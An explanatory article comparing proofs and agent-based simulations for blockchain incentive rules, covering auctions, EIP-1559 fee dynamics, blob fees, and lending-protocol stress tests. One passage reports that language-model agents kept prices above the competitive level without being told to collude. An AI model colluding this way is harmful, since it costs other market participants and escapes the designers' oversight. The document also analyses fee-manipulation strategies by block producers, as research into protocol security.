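# Simulating Incentive Mechanisms for On-Chain AI Agents Before Launch: What It Reveals That Mathematical Analysis Misses

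## What mechanism design proves and what a simulation adds

Mechanism design is the mathematical study of choosing rules so that self-interested participants still produce the result the designer wants. These rules, called the mechanism, turn participants' actions into outcomes and payments, as an auction format turns bids into a winner and a price. Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, traces the field to papers that the economist Leonid Hurwicz published between 1960 and 1973. Designers of blockchain protocols have adopted it because a protocol is largely a scheme of payments meant to make strangers behave usefully.

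Many of these designers also build an agent-based simulation before launch. This is a model in which many separate decision-makers act under shared rules, and the modeller observes the overall result instead of assuming it. Proof and simulation yield different kinds of knowledge about the same rules. It is a newer and harder question whether either kind carries over to AI agents, which may trade and pay on a blockchain using strategies nobody wrote by hand.

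### The second-price auction

The economist William Vickrey analysed the standard example in 1961. Each bidder submits a sealed bid for a single item, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid.

Suppose the item is worth 10 to a bidder, Ann. If the highest rival bid is 7, Ann wins by bidding 10, pays 7 and gains 3. Bidding 8 or 12 would change nothing, because she would still pay 7, and bidding 6 would lose her the item. If the highest rival bid is 11, she loses by bidding 10 and pays nothing, while any winning bid would make her pay 11 for something worth 10 to her. So whatever her rivals bid, Ann can't do better than bidding 10. Aldridge (2026) explains in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* that the price a winner pays never depends on her own bid, so she gains nothing by bidding below her value.

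A strategy is a full plan of action: what to bid for each value the item might have, given whatever the bidder can see. An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no participant gains by deviating alone. Ann's position is better than equilibrium, since bidding her value is best whatever the others do, and a mechanism with that property for everyone is strategy-proof. Novikov gives the formal condition:

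u_i(F(θ_i, θ_−i), θ_i) ≥ u_i(F(θ_i′, θ_−i), θ_i)

Here θ_i is the true preferences of participant i, θ_i′ is any false report, θ_−i is the reports of everyone else, F is the rule that picks the outcome, and u_i is how much participant i values that outcome. The inequality must hold for every participant, every true preference, every false report and every combination of reports by others.

Most mechanisms offer something weaker. In a first-price auction the winner pays her own bid, so Ann gains nothing by bidding her full value of 10 and has to guess how much less to bid. Suppose there are two bidders, each with a value equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 20, and Ann's rival bids half his value. A bid of b (up to 10) then wins with probability b/10, so her expected gain is (10 − b) × b/10, which is highest at b = 5. Bidding half one's value is therefore the best reply to a rival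 who does the same, so these strategies form an equilibrium. But Ann's best bid depends on what her rival does. If he always bids 2, she should bid slightly more than 2.

Which of the two guarantees holds can depend on procedural details that look harmless. Dobzinski, Ron and Vondrak (2022), in *On the Hardness of Dominant Strategy Mechanism Design*, keep Vickrey's payment rule but have the bidders announce their bids publicly, one after another. Ann, who values the item at 10, goes first. Her rivals follow the strategy "bid 0, unless Ann bids 10, in which case bid 9". If she bids truthfully, she pays 9 and gains 1; if she bids 11, she pays nothing and gains 10. The rivals' strategy is odd, and truthful bidding is still safe in a weaker sense, because no bidder regrets telling the truth if all the others tell it too. But pending transactions on a public blockchain are often visible before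 they settle, and a trading program can follow any strategy someone codes, however odd.

A proof covers every case that meets its assumptions. The auction argument deals with infinitely many rival bids in a few lines. Impossibility theorems go further and cover every mechanism at once. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when a buyer and a seller have private valuations with overlapping ranges, no rules of trade can simultaneously complete every worthwhile deal, keep both sides honest, leave neither worse off for taking part, and do without an outside subsidy. Simulation could never establish this, because a simulator tests one set of rules at a time.

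### What the proof takes for granted

Vickrey's theorem, as stated in Giacomo Bonanno's textbook *Game Theory* (2015), applies to a bidder who is "selfish and greedy", meaning that she cares only about her own item and her own money. A typical theorem has several such conditions. The designer knows every possible action and knows the participants' preferences, or at least has a good description of them. Those preferences are fixed, and participants optimise. Nobody has contracts or side payments outside the mechanism, and the organiser runs the auction honestly. Often, the game also takes place only once.

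The action set is the first part of the model that blockchains complicate, because an account costs little or nothing to open and one party can pose as fifty bidders, using what are called Sybil identities. *On Sybil-proof Mechanisms* (2024) studies the standard setting, where a single number describes each bidder's preferences. It shows that among rules that treat bidders alike, waste nothing and never penalise a higher bid, the only Sybil-proof one gives everything to the highest bidder and breaks ties at random. The second-price auction is therefore Sybil-proof. Any such rule that splits the good among several unequal bidders is not, even if it seems sensible when identities are honest. Designers have more options only if they accept a guarantee that holds on average over a known distribution of values.

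The conditions about honest organisers and outside deals can fail too. In what is called shill bidding, a seller who sees that Ann has bid 10 and the runner-up 7 can invent a bid of 9.9, raising the price Ann pays from 7 to 9.9. Vickrey's argument then fails, because the price depends on Ann's own bid. *Open vs. Sealed* (2026) lists shill bidding among the reasons second-price auctions remain rare outside a few fields such as online advertising. *Credibility in Second-Price Auctions* (2021) points out that mere suspicion of rigging may keep bidders away or make them bid less. On a blockchain, the miner, who assembles the next batch of transactions, acts as the auctioneer. *What Can Cryptography Do For Decentralized Mechanism Design?* (Shi, Chung and Wu, 2022) stresses that a miner can deviate from the rules or collude with bidders. The colluders don't need to trust each other, because a program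 on the chain can enforce their deal.

When an assumption fails, theorists can revise the model and prove new results, but those results cover only the threats they have defined. Chung and Shi did this for a realistic threat, a colluding miner, and proved that when block space is limited, no non-trivial fee mechanism can withstand both lying by users and collusion between the miner and a single user. *Side Contract Commitment Attacks on Blockchains* (2023) argues that this research defines "side contract" too narrowly. The definition covers payments between miner and users but omits more general commitments, in which a participant uses a contract to commit in advance to how they will respond to others.

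Language-model agents, which are large language models with tools and a goal, do not reliably meet the conditions about preferences and optimising. According to *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), the same model ranks outcomes differently under different prompts, so it lacks the fixed preferences a theorem needs. The paper also reports that GPT-4, a model from 2023, solved only 53.4% of games in which it had complete information. Newer models have very likely improved on that score, but the point about prompts does not depend on it. In a bidding task in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, almost never bid exactly its value. The outcome's efficiency could still look the same, so a designer who checked only outcomes would have missed this.

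The evidence is mixed. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) tested rules that pair participants without using money. Under the strategy-proof rules, the agents mostly told the truth and behaved more as the theory predicts than people do, though the strength of the effect varied with the model and the prompt. The paper also suggests that simple rules hold up better than ones that require long reasoning. It seems best to measure case by case whether language models optimise as the theory assumes.

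A theorem about one auction doesn't cover how bidders behave across a series of auctions, even if every auction in the series satisfies it. Bidders who meet every few seconds can adjust to one another, and *The Deterministic Horizon* cites language models that kept prices above the competitive level without being told to collude.

### Why mistakes on a blockchain are expensive

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep in agreement without a central owner. On Ethereum, the ledger also stores programs. The Ethereum documentation page *Introduction to smart contracts* describes a smart contract as code and data at an address on the chain, with its own balance. Once deployed, it runs as programmed, and no user controls it. By default, nobody can delete it, and interactions with it are irreversible.

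Most protocols pay their participants in tokens, which are units of value that a smart contract tracks. Damjanovic (2022), in *Token Engineering and Design of complex systems*, notes that a token can serve any of the functions of money, and a protocol can also use tokens to reward whatever behaviour its designers want. Every Ethereum transaction requires a fee based on gas, the unit in which the network measures computation. *Gas and fees* gives the example of a simple transfer that uses 21,000 units of gas. At a price of 12 gwei per unit (a gwei is a billionth of an ether, Ethereum's currency), the sender pays 0.000252 ether. The network keeps the fee even if the transaction fails while running. Bidding therefore always costs money, even when the bid is unsuccessful, whereas the textbook auction has no fee for bidding.

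Developers have ways around the permanence of code. The most common is a proxy, a fixed contract that users deal with. It holds the money and passes each request to a second contract, which the developers can later replace. *Immutable in Principle, Upgradeable by Design* (2024) found that only 3% of 44 million contracts were upgradeable proxies, though that figure doesn't measure their share of the money held in contracts. Whoever can change the code can abuse that power, so many protocols add a timelock, a compulsory delay between approving a change and carrying it out. *Upgrading smart contracts* notes that the timelock also delays urgent repairs.

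Compound, a lending protocol on Ethereum, had this problem in 2021. Since June 2020 it had paid lenders and borrowers in COMP, a token that also carries votes on the protocol's rules. *Leading DeFi Protocol Compound Leaked Over $100 Million in Rewards* (Blockworks, 2021) reports that after about a year the rewards had unintended side effects, such as letting people borrow a bitcoin-backed token at an effectively negative interest rate. Voters unanimously passed a correction, Proposal 62, which took effect on 29 September 2021. The new code had a bug that let some users claim far more COMP than intended.

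The Block's *Compound bug leaves $80 million in COMP at risk of being misrewarded* quotes Compound's founder, Robert Leshner, telling users there were "no admin controls or community tools to disable the COMP distribution". Any change had to go through a seven-day process. A community member submitted an emergency proposal within hours but withdrew it after the vote because it would have broken other companies' software. Compound (2021) dates the working patch to 8 October in its newsletter. By then, users had returned 163,000 COMP, but about 200,000 more, worth some $60 million at the time, were still missing.

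The negative interest rate was a flaw in the incentives that existed even though the code worked as intended. No analysis of the intended rules would have found the overpayment, because it was a flaw in the code.

Operators may also be unable to stop an attack at all, rather than just slow to do so. In November 2025, attackers took more than $120 million from Balancer, a blockchain exchange. The exchange said many of the affected pools were too old for it to pause (FXStreet, 2025).

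### How an agent-based simulation works

*An Agent-Based Model Framework for Utility-Based Cryptoeconomies* (Karra, Mellan and colleagues, 2023) models Filecoin, a network that pays people to store data. Storage providers have to lock up Filecoin tokens as collateral to add capacity. Each day the network creates new tokens and shares them among providers in proportion to their capacity, except that capacity holding verified data counts ten times as much.

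The model starts from a state that records how much storage the network has and how many tokens are in circulation, locked up or destroyed. Karra and colleagues wrote three decision rules for the agents. One agent adds the same amount of capacity every day, regardless of news. Another forecasts its reward per token of collateral and adds capacity only if the forecast exceeds a threshold. The third calculates the present value of expected rewards minus costs for several storage periods and picks the best, or adds nothing if all of them lose money.

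Every simulated day, the program collects the agents' decisions and updates the state by adding the new capacity, locking the collateral and paying out the rewards. Each agent's action is a function of the agent and the history of the state, and the next day's state is a function of all the actions and that history. This loop matters because the agents affect each other through it. As more capacity joins, each unit earns a smaller share, and at some point the cautious agents stop adding more.

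The collateral a simulated agent must post depends on what all the others do on the same day. The agent cannot know this, so it uses the previous day's figure. An equilibrium analysis would normally make the agent's expectation consistent with what the others do. In the simulation the agent can be a day out of date, as a real one might be, and the modeller can watch whether such small errors die away or build up.

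Karra and colleagues' framework is deterministic. Other modellers add random inputs, such as a volatile token price or users who arrive at irregular times. One run then proves little, so they repeat the simulation hundreds or thousands of times with fresh random draws (the Monte Carlo method), and repeat that whole set of runs for different settings of the rules (a parameter sweep). They also have to decide what counts as success. *Engineering Token Economy with System Modeling* (2019) used growth in a platform's use and in the value of its token, together with low variance in the price of the service. The choice of measure matters because average growth can be high even in a system that collapses in one run out of a hundred.

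cadCAD, a Python package that Michael Zargham's team at the firm BlockScience developed, supplies the frame for such work: the modeller writes the state variables, the decision functions and the update functions, and the package takes care of repeated runs and sweeps. TokenSPICE lets simulated agents act on the smart contracts themselves, inside a working copy of the machine that executes Ethereum programs, so the modeller need not restate the rules as equations. Compound's troubles show why that matters. A model in equations, with borrowers who chase rewards, could have revealed the negative interest rate. Only a model that ran the actual code had a chance of catching the overpayment.

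Simulation is useful for systems too complex to solve mathematically. *Token Economics in Real-Life* (2019), which used cadCAD to design a token for the Insolar network, acknowledges that simulation handles many kinds of stakeholder but gives up elegant formulas. It also gives up proof that the rules will hold. A run that ends in disaster proves that the rules can fail under the modelled conditions, but a thousand runs that end well show only that these agents did not break them under those conditions. A million simulations of the auction with public bids could miss the flaw that Dobzinski and colleagues found by reasoning, if all the simulated bidders were truthful.

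*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) proposes using the two methods together to plan a token economy for AI agents. The simulated agents would start with the strategies that equilibrium analysis predicts. The modellers would then put the system under stress and use any gap between the long-run results and the formulas to revise the formulas. The plan is sensible, but agents that start with the predicted strategies may stay close to them.

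### Scripted, learning and language-model participants

With scripted agents, like those in the Filecoin model, the modeller assumes the behaviour. How much that matters depends on the rules. Aldridge recalls a 1993 experiment by Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder in which simulated traders bid at random in a double auction, a market where buyers and sellers both name prices. The traders realised nearly as much of the possible gain as human traders did when a budget constraint stopped them from trading at a loss, but not without it. The rules of that market largely determined the outcome, so almost any script would have produced a similar result. If people can exploit a reward scheme, however, the result depends on whether the modeller thought of the exploit.

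If an agent learns by trial and error, the modeller doesn't have to supply its strategy. The agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and repeats those that bring higher rewards. The modeller still has to specify the available actions, the reward, what the agent can see, how long it trains and which opponents it trains against. Bidding agents of this kind have found strategies that their programmers did not write. However, they cannot find a strategy that requires an action the modeller left out, and the strategies they learn are suited to the opponents they trained against.

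A language model's behaviour is largely set by training that the protocol's designer had no part in. The designer picks a model, writes a prompt and provides tools, and has to assume that real participants will use something similar. Because these agents act through language, they can also make errors that a list of bids would not capture. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* describes agents that settled for an even split because it sounded fair, and one that included the word "ACCEPT" in a counter-offer. In *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains*, Algithami (2026) sees the central tension as being between a model whose output can vary between runs on the same input and a chain that executes whatever it receives exactly and irreversibly.

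In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) call a set of markets in which AI agents deal with one another a "sandbox economy" and sort such economies by two properties. The first is origin, meaning whether somebody built the economy on purpose or it emerged as people adopted the technology. The second is permeability, the degree to which events inside and outside the economy affect each other. A simulation before launch is deliberate and almost sealed, so a crash in it harms no one. AI agents already make payments on public blockchains, and Tomašev and colleagues expect the actual agent economy to be accidental and highly permeable unless someone intervenes. They cite the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading set off a sudden market collapse, as a warning of what could spill over.

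Isolation makes a simulation safe, but it also excludes other protocols, private deals and attackers who devise their own strategies. A modeller can include some of these, but only the ones they think of, and a theorist has the same limit when writing down a set of possible actions. So for any given set of rules, which failures does the simulation cover that the theorem doesn't, and which does neither cover?

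## Ethereum's transaction fee rule: a theorem about bids and the behaviour of prices over time

Until August 2021, Ethereum sold block space by first-price auction, in which the producer of the next block took the highest offers per unit of gas. Users had to guess how much to offer and often overpaid. Ethereum Improvement Proposal 1559 (EIP-1559) replaced the auction with a price that the protocol calculates.

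The change was contentious. Respondents to a community survey named the lack of a formal specification or proof among the main risks, according to the computer scientist Tim Roughgarden's *Transaction Fee Mechanism Design* (2021). He had already supplied the proof before launch in *Transaction Fee Mechanism Design for the Ethereum Blockchain* (2020), which analysed the incentives of users and block producers (then miners, now validators). Other researchers simulated the rule in the same period, and the public ledger has since recorded what happened. The rule still matters because Arbitrum, Base, Optimism, Avalanche and other networks use variants of it, according to Berger, Felten and Fritsch's *The Economic Security of Exponential EIP-1559* (2026).

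### The update rule

Each block has a base fee, a price per unit of gas that every transaction in the block must pay. The network destroys this money, or "burns" it. Users can add a tip for the block's producer, and they set a fee cap, the most they will pay per unit in total. If the base fee is 100 gwei, a user with a tip of 4 and a cap of 200 pays 104, of which the producer gets 4. The protocol sets the next base fee according to how full the last block was:

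next base fee = base fee × (1 + 1/8 × (gas used − target)/target)

A block can hold up to twice the target. A full block therefore raises the fee by 12.5%, an empty one lowers it by 12.5%, and a block exactly at the target leaves it unchanged.

Roughgarden works through an example of a demand surge with a target of 12.5 million gas. The base fee has settled at 33.33 gwei when demand doubles at every price. Demand stays doubled for six blocks and then returns to normal.

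| Block | Demand | Base fee (gwei) | Gas used (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | normal | 33.33 | 12.50 |
| 2 | doubled | 33.33 | 25.00 |
| 3 | doubled | 37.50 | 24.38 |
| 4 | doubled | 41.95 | 23.71 |
| 5 | doubled | 46.65 | 23.00 |
| 6 | doubled | 51.55 | 22.27 |
| 7 | doubled | 56.59 | 21.51 |
| 8 | normal | 61.69 | 10.37 |

Block 2 is full, so the fee rises by 12.5% to 37.50 gwei. At that price users want 24.38 million gas, 95% above the target, so the fee then rises by 11.9%. If blocks had been fixed at 12.5 million gas, the price that balances supply and demand would have jumped immediately to 116.67 gwei. Here the larger blocks absorb much of the surge and the fee peaks at 61.69 gwei, although it would have kept climbing towards 116.67 gwei if the surge had lasted.

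The fee falls more slowly than it rose. Block 8 is only 17% below the target, so the next fee is 60.38, and the one after that 59.15. If demand stayed the same, the fee would still be about a tenth above its old level 60 blocks later. If demand vanished, the fee would fall much faster. Five empty blocks would take it from 61.69 to 53.98, 47.23, 41.33, 36.16 and 31.64, undoing the whole rise.

### What Roughgarden proved

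The proofs take the base fee as given and cover the decisions that users and producers make for a single block.

Users have an obvious best bid, with a fee cap equal to what the transaction is worth to them and a tip that just covers the producer's cost of including it. Suppose the base fee plus that cost is 34 gwei per unit of gas. A user whose transaction is worth 50 gwei per unit is included and gains 16, and no other bid would gain more. A user whose transaction is worth 30 is not included, and any bid high enough to change that would lose money.

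This result holds only if the other users bid in the same way, so the guarantee is weaker than strategy-proofness. If others overstate their caps, they can fill the block and force an honest user to compete. The base fee also must not be "excessively low", which it is when the users willing to pay it want more gas than a full block can hold. The surge in the table only just meets this condition, since demand in block 2 is exactly 25 million. Roughgarden finds that a slightly larger surge produces five blocks in a row that fail it. In those blocks users compete through their tips, as in the old first-price auction.

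For producers, the result holds at any level of demand, but it assumes that they are "myopic", meaning they care only about their income from the current block. Such a producer earns the most by including the transactions with the highest tips and adding no fake ones. Shill bids, which undermine second-price auctions, are unprofitable here because the producer would have to burn the base fee on every fake transaction.

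Roughgarden also proved that a producer and a group of users cannot jointly gain from a private deal over one block, since the amount burned per unit of gas is the same whatever they agree to. The network therefore has to burn the base fee or otherwise keep it from the block's producer. A producer who received the base fee could privately refund part of it to users, recreating the first-price auction outside the protocol.

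Roughgarden notes that these results hold however the protocol derives the base fee from past blocks, so they cannot show whether 1/8 is a sensible step, whether the fee settles down, or how often it will be excessively low. He calls the update rule "somewhat arbitrary" and leaves its tuning to experiment. He also gives an example, credited to Ferreira, Moroz and Stern, in which a similar rule with larger steps makes the fee alternate between two values forever while demand stays the same. He thought this might be unlikely in a real deployment.

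### Simulated users and a proof of chaos

Barnabé Monnot, a researcher at the Ethereum Foundation, simulated the sequence of blocks. His first notebook, described in the forum post *EIP 1559 simulations*, generated demand between blocks but left out users who react to the market and producers who act strategically. His later package, abm1559, added the reacting users. In the notebooks released with it (Monnot, 2021, *Agent-based simulation environment for EIP 1559*), users with different values and costs arrive at random and decide whether to transact after seeing the current fee. When all users drew their values from one unchanging distribution, the base fee always settled at a level that depended on the chain's congestion. It took time to adjust when demand shifted quickly.

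"Always" held for the populations he simulated, but Leonardos, Monnot and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamical Analysis of the EIP-1559 Ethereum Fee Market*, found populations for which it fails. In their example, a block holds 1,000 transactions and the target is 500. 3,000 users arrive before each block, with values spread evenly between 200 and 230. A fee of 225 would bring in exactly 500 of them, but the fee never settles there.

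Suppose the fee stands at 210. More than 1,000 users will pay that, so the block is full and the fee rises to 236.25. Nobody will pay that, so the next block is empty and the fee drops to 206.7. The next block is full again and the fee rises to 232.6, then another empty block brings it down to 203.5, and so on. The fee keeps swinging because its steps are too big for the narrow range of prices over which demand falls from all users to none.

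Leonardos and colleagues worked out how small the step must be to guarantee that the fee settles. When just enough users arrive to fill a block and their values are spread evenly around a midpoint, the formula implies that a step of 1/8 is small enough if the spread is at least about 14% of the midpoint. Narrower spreads and heavier demand both make it more likely that the fee won't settle. Automated traders that run the same valuation software might have more tightly bunched values than people do, though nobody tested this in these studies.

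They also proved that, however small the step size, some distribution of values makes the fee chaotic in the sense that the mathematicians Li and Yorke defined in 1975. This means that cycles of every length exist, and that uncountably many starting fees have paths that keep coming arbitrarily close together and separating again. In practice, nobody could forecast the fee far ahead. The fee does eventually stay within 12.5% of the level that would balance the market, but block sizes can swing between full and empty.

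So researchers found the instability that the first proofs left out largely through another proof. Roughgarden had studied one block with a given fee, while Leonardos and colleagues studied how the fee changes from one block to the next. Monnot's benchmark simulation also tracked these changes, but its users' values varied enough for the fee to settle.

The same paper's equations assume that users who miss a block go away, but on Ethereum their transactions can wait in a shared pool. Leonardos and colleagues examined the effect of this in 720 agent-based simulations of 600 blocks each, with varying demand and different rules for clearing the pool. When the pool dropped every transaction whose cap had fallen below the base fee, violent swings in block size almost never occurred. When it kept those within a third of the base fee, swings became about as common as under any looser rule. Waiting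 transactions pile up, and a small fall in the fee makes many of them eligible at once. Producers benefit from the backlog, though, because they can use it to fill blocks when demand is low.

All the producers in these runs were myopic. The modellers justified this by citing Roughgarden's result that myopic producers have no reason to deviate, so the simulation could not test his assumption of myopia.

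### What happened after launch

The first measurements fitted the analysis of the dynamics well. In *Transaction Fees on a Honeymoon*, Reijsbergen, Sridhar and colleagues studied the first month of EIP-1559 and found that it met its goals on average but behaved chaotically over short periods, with blocks alternating between full and empty.

*Optimality Despite Chaos in Fee Markets* (Leonardos, Reijsbergen and colleagues, 2022) helps explain why the average block size could be so close to the target. It proves that the long-run average lies between the target and about 6.3% above it, whether or not the fee settles. The average can exceed the target because the rule is slightly asymmetric. A full block followed by an empty one multiplies the fee by 9/8 × 7/8 = 63/64, so equal numbers of each would slowly lower the fee. If every block is either full or empty, a little over 53% must be full to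 keep the fee within bounds in the long run, which puts the average about 6.3% above the target. Less extreme blocks give a smaller excess. The proof needs hardly any assumptions about users, because the fee cannot rise or fall forever.

The measured excess was about 2.9% while miners produced the blocks, and it stayed near that level even as the base fee fell from around 100 gwei in January 2022 to around 10 in August. It dropped to about 2.0% after Ethereum switched to proof-of-stake in September 2022, a change that made blocks arrive at regular intervals. Leonardos and colleagues suggest that the steadier timing may explain the drop but leave the question open. They also proved that a version of the rule with an exponential formula would hit the target exactly.

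The central promise to users also seems to have come true. *Empirical Analysis of EIP-1559* (2022) examined fees and waiting times after launch. As summarised by Azouvi, Goren and colleagues (2023) in *Base Fee Manipulation In Ethereum's EIP-1559 Transaction Fee Mechanism*, the study concluded that fees had become easier to estimate and delays shorter.

Theorists have since answered another question about many blocks, the cost of a sustained attack, without modelling demand. Roughgarden had calculated the cost of flooding the network with full blocks. Starting from a base fee of 1 gwei, five minutes would cost about 1.9 ether and thirty minutes about 275,000 ether. Berger and colleagues looked for the cheapest way to push a given amount of gas through a chain over a longer period. Under the exponential version of the rule, the attacker should normally use no gas until the fee falls to its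 minimum, then use exactly the target for as long as possible, and fill every block at the end. A designer can calculate the cost of this plan and choose settings that make it too expensive. Every other pattern of use costs at least as much, so the guarantee also covers strategies nobody has thought of.

### Producers who look beyond one block

Roughgarden considered patient producers informally. A cartel that controlled more than half the network could publish empty blocks until the base fee reached its minimum, then collect as tips the fees that the protocol would otherwise have burned. He argued that the cartel would be fragile, because each member would gain by filling its own blocks while the others held back. The simulator abm1559 could represent this strategy once someone had thought of it. In *MEV after EIP-1559* (2021), Flashbots, a research organisation that studies how producers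 profit from their control of blocks, added colluding miners to the simulator.

Azouvi and colleagues showed that a single producer may be able to profit from lowering the base fee without a cartel. They kept Roughgarden's model, including steady demand, but let producers care about future income. Say the base fee is 100 gwei and the usual tip is 4. A large producer publishes an empty block on her first turn after someone else's, which costs her the tips and lowers the base fee to 87.5. If she also gets the next turn, she publishes a block of exactly the target size, which keeps the fee there. Users who would have paid 104 can now pay 102 in total and still give her a tip of 14.5. She can keep publishing target-size blocks until another producer's turn comes.

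She comes out ahead if her share of the turns, multiplied by 14.5, exceeds the 4 that she would otherwise have earned. That requires a share above about 28%. The general condition is

p > ε / (φb* + (1 − α)ε)

where p is her share, ε the usual tip, b* the usual base fee, φ the step of 1/8, and α the part of the tip that users keep as their reward for going along (one half in this example). Azouvi and colleagues note that one entity already held more than 30% of Ethereum's staking power. Producers also know their turns 32 to 62 blocks ahead, so an attacker can wait until she has two in a row.

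The fragility argument also gets weaker. If one producer with 30% manipulates the fee, another with slightly more than 20% can gain by keeping her own blocks at the target size and the fee low, without any agreement between them. This holds only when a completely full block would add little revenue. When it would add a lot, she does better by filling it, as Roughgarden expected.

A user can also start the manipulation by bribing a producer to leave a block empty. With the same numbers, this is profitable for anyone whose transactions take up more than about a third of a target-sized block, provided other users are slow to adjust their tips. A contract that commits its owner to paying could make the bribe more credible.

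These results come from a model, and the attack works only if users notice the lower fee and raise their tips to match. They are still a serious objection to relying on the original theorem, because the large producers who could profit from the attack are the least likely to be myopic.

The obvious repairs have drawbacks. Halving the step to 1/16 would roughly double the share an attacker needs, but the fee would then respond more slowly to real changes in demand. Averaging the sizes of the last two blocks makes the attack more profitable, because the empty block holds the fee down for longer. Azouvi and colleagues propose an average that gives progressively less weight to older blocks. In their simulations, which averaged 10,000 runs for each setting, the attack was profitable in far fewer cases than under the existing rule. Simulation was useful here for testing a repair against a strategy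 they had found by analysis.

### The same kind of rule for blob fees

In March 2024 Ethereum began selling a second kind of space. Networks that process transactions elsewhere and record their data on Ethereum can attach that data to blocks in large packages called blobs. Blobs have their own base fee, which rises when blocks carry more than a target number of them and falls when they carry fewer. In *Apples of the Infinite Garden*, a children's book which uses apples to represent blobs, the target is six every 12 seconds, the maximum is nine, and the price rises by around 10% after a busy round.

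Anyone who posts a blob also pays for ordinary gas, which Ethereum's developers call execution gas. A contributor to the *EIP-7918* discussion thread explains that the blob fee formula does not include the execution fee, and that when the execution fee makes up most of the cost, changes in the blob fee hardly affect how many blobs people buy.

Suppose the execution part costs 1,000 and the blob part costs 1. Raising the blob fee by 10% adds only 0.01% to the total. The blob fee would have to grow about a hundredfold to make up a tenth of the total. At 10% per block, that takes nearly 50 busy blocks, or about ten minutes. Until then, buyers may want more blobs than a block can carry and have to outbid each other with tips. So Roughgarden's exception for an excessively low base fee, which he associated with sudden surges, can last for some time after a fairly modest rise in demand.

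This fault is the reverse of the one Leonardos and colleagues found. In their example, demand reacted so strongly to price that a single fee step overshot. Here demand hardly reacts, so the fee needs many steps to have any effect.

In *EIP-7918*, Elowsson, Adams and D'Amato (2025) proposed a price floor for blobs tied to the execution base fee, and Ethereum adopted it in the Fusaka upgrade of December 2025. The protocol calculates the blob fee from a running total of excess blob use. Normally each block adds the amount used and subtracts the target. When the fee is below the floor, the protocol skips the subtraction, so the total rises with any use and cannot fall. *Considerations for the BLOB_BASE_COST in EIP-7918* gives a preliminary floor of one eighth of the execution base fee. It lists two purposes for the floor: to keep the blob fee in the range where changes affect demand, and to charge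 for at least part of the computing work that blobs impose on the network.

One participant in the *EIP-7918* discussion objected that blobs and execution gas are complementary goods, like appliances and electricity. More expensive electricity reduces demand for appliances, but it would be absurd to raise appliance prices in response. This is a fair point about what blobs should cost, but it doesn't resolve the complaint about speed. A fee that has fallen too low for buyers to notice still needs many blocks to rise enough to limit demand.

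## The Compound lending stress test and the later attack on Aave

Lending protocols are harder to analyse than Ethereum's fee rule. Theorists could prove a good deal about the fee rule while knowing very little about Ethereum's users. A lending protocol's safety depends on prices it does not set, on outside markets that can absorb a sudden sale, and on strangers who will carry out that sale for a profit. In early 2020, the lending protocol Compound had about $25 million of stablecoin loans outstanding. Gauntlet, a firm that simulates blockchain protocols, tested whether Compound could grow safely.

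Kao, Chitra and colleagues (2020) reported in *An Analysis of the Market Risk to Participants in the Compound Protocol* that borrowing could grow more than tenfold with a "sub-1% chance of default", even if the price of ether became as volatile as it had ever been. In November 2022 a trader used a strategy that the simulated borrowers of 2020 could not have followed, and left bad debt at Aave, a similar protocol for which Gauntlet also ran simulations.

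### How liquidation protects lenders

A borrower on Compound must post collateral worth more than the loan. At the settings Gauntlet tested, $100 of ether supported a loan of up to $75 in a stablecoin, a token meant to stay at one dollar. If the debt rises above 75% of the collateral's value, anyone may repay part of it and take collateral worth 5% more than the repayment. People who do this are called liquidators, and the extra 5% is their bonus.

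Suppose a borrower owes $100 and the ether securing her loan has fallen to $130. A liquidator repays $50 of the debt and takes $52.50 of the ether. The borrower now owes $50 against $77.50 of ether, or about 65% of its value, and the loan is safe again. If nobody liquidates the loan and the ether falls below $100, she has no reason to repay, and the lenders bear the shortfall.

Liquidation can fail because the price falls too fast, or because the market for the collateral is so thin that selling it would cost more than the bonus. Liquidators' sales can also push the price down and put more loans at risk, which is called a cascade.

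### The simulated market

Gauntlet ran Compound's actual contracts inside a custom version of Ethereum's virtual machine, and its simulated agents sent the same transactions as real users. Kao and colleagues point out that Ethereum's number format and the differing precision of its tokens can cause costly numerical errors. An equation-based model would have missed these errors.

The price of ether followed geometric Brownian motion, a standard model in finance:

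dS = μS dt + σS dW

Here S is the price, μ its average rate of growth, σ its volatility and dW a small random shock. A daily volatility of 20% means the price typically moves roughly 20% up or down in a day. The price never jumps in this model, and a bad hour does not make another more likely.

The simulated borrowers posted ether and borrowed the stablecoin DAI. Gauntlet fitted their collateral sizes and safety margins to Compound's past records. The liquidators watched every loan continuously, acted whenever the bonus exceeded their costs, and immediately sold the ether on a large exchange. Kao and colleagues treat immediate sale as the worst case because it puts the most pressure on the price. But these liquidators are also never absent or slow, which is a favorable assumption. The simulation also held gas costs constant, although real ones had spiked in the crash of March 2020.

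### Why volatility limits the size of a liquidation

A large sale uses up the best offers in a market, so the seller's average price is worse than the quoted one. This difference is called slippage. Gauntlet assumed that it grows in proportion to both volatility and the size of the sale:

Δp = Iσq

Here q is the amount sold and I is a constant that Gauntlet estimated from the order book of the exchange Coinbase Pro. A liquidation pays only if the bonus exceeds slippage and fees. With q in dollars and all costs as fractions of the sale, the condition is

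b > kσq + f + g/q

where b is the bonus, f the exchange's fee, g the gas cost in dollars, and k the slippage constant restated for these units. Gas hardly matters for large sales. Leaving it out gives the largest profitable liquidation:

q_max = (b − f)/(kσ)

Take a bonus of 5%, an exchange fee of 0.5% and, purely for illustration, a k of 0.05 per million dollars.

| Daily volatility | Slippage on a $1 million sale | Largest profitable sale | Most profitable sale |
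|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.15% | $30 million | $15 million |
| 20% | 1% | $4.5 million | $2.25 million |
| 45% | 2.25% | $2 million | $1 million |

The most profitable sale is half the largest one, because beyond that point the extra slippage on the whole sale outweighs the extra bonus.

Higher volatility also means more loans need to be liquidated. A borrower with $200 of ether and $100 of debt crosses the 75% limit if ether falls by a third. If ether's price follows geometric Brownian motion with no average growth, the chance of this happening within a day, calculated with a textbook formula, is about 5% when volatility is 20% and about 44% when it is 45%. So the chance that this loan needs liquidating rises more than eightfold, while the largest profitable sale shrinks by more than half.

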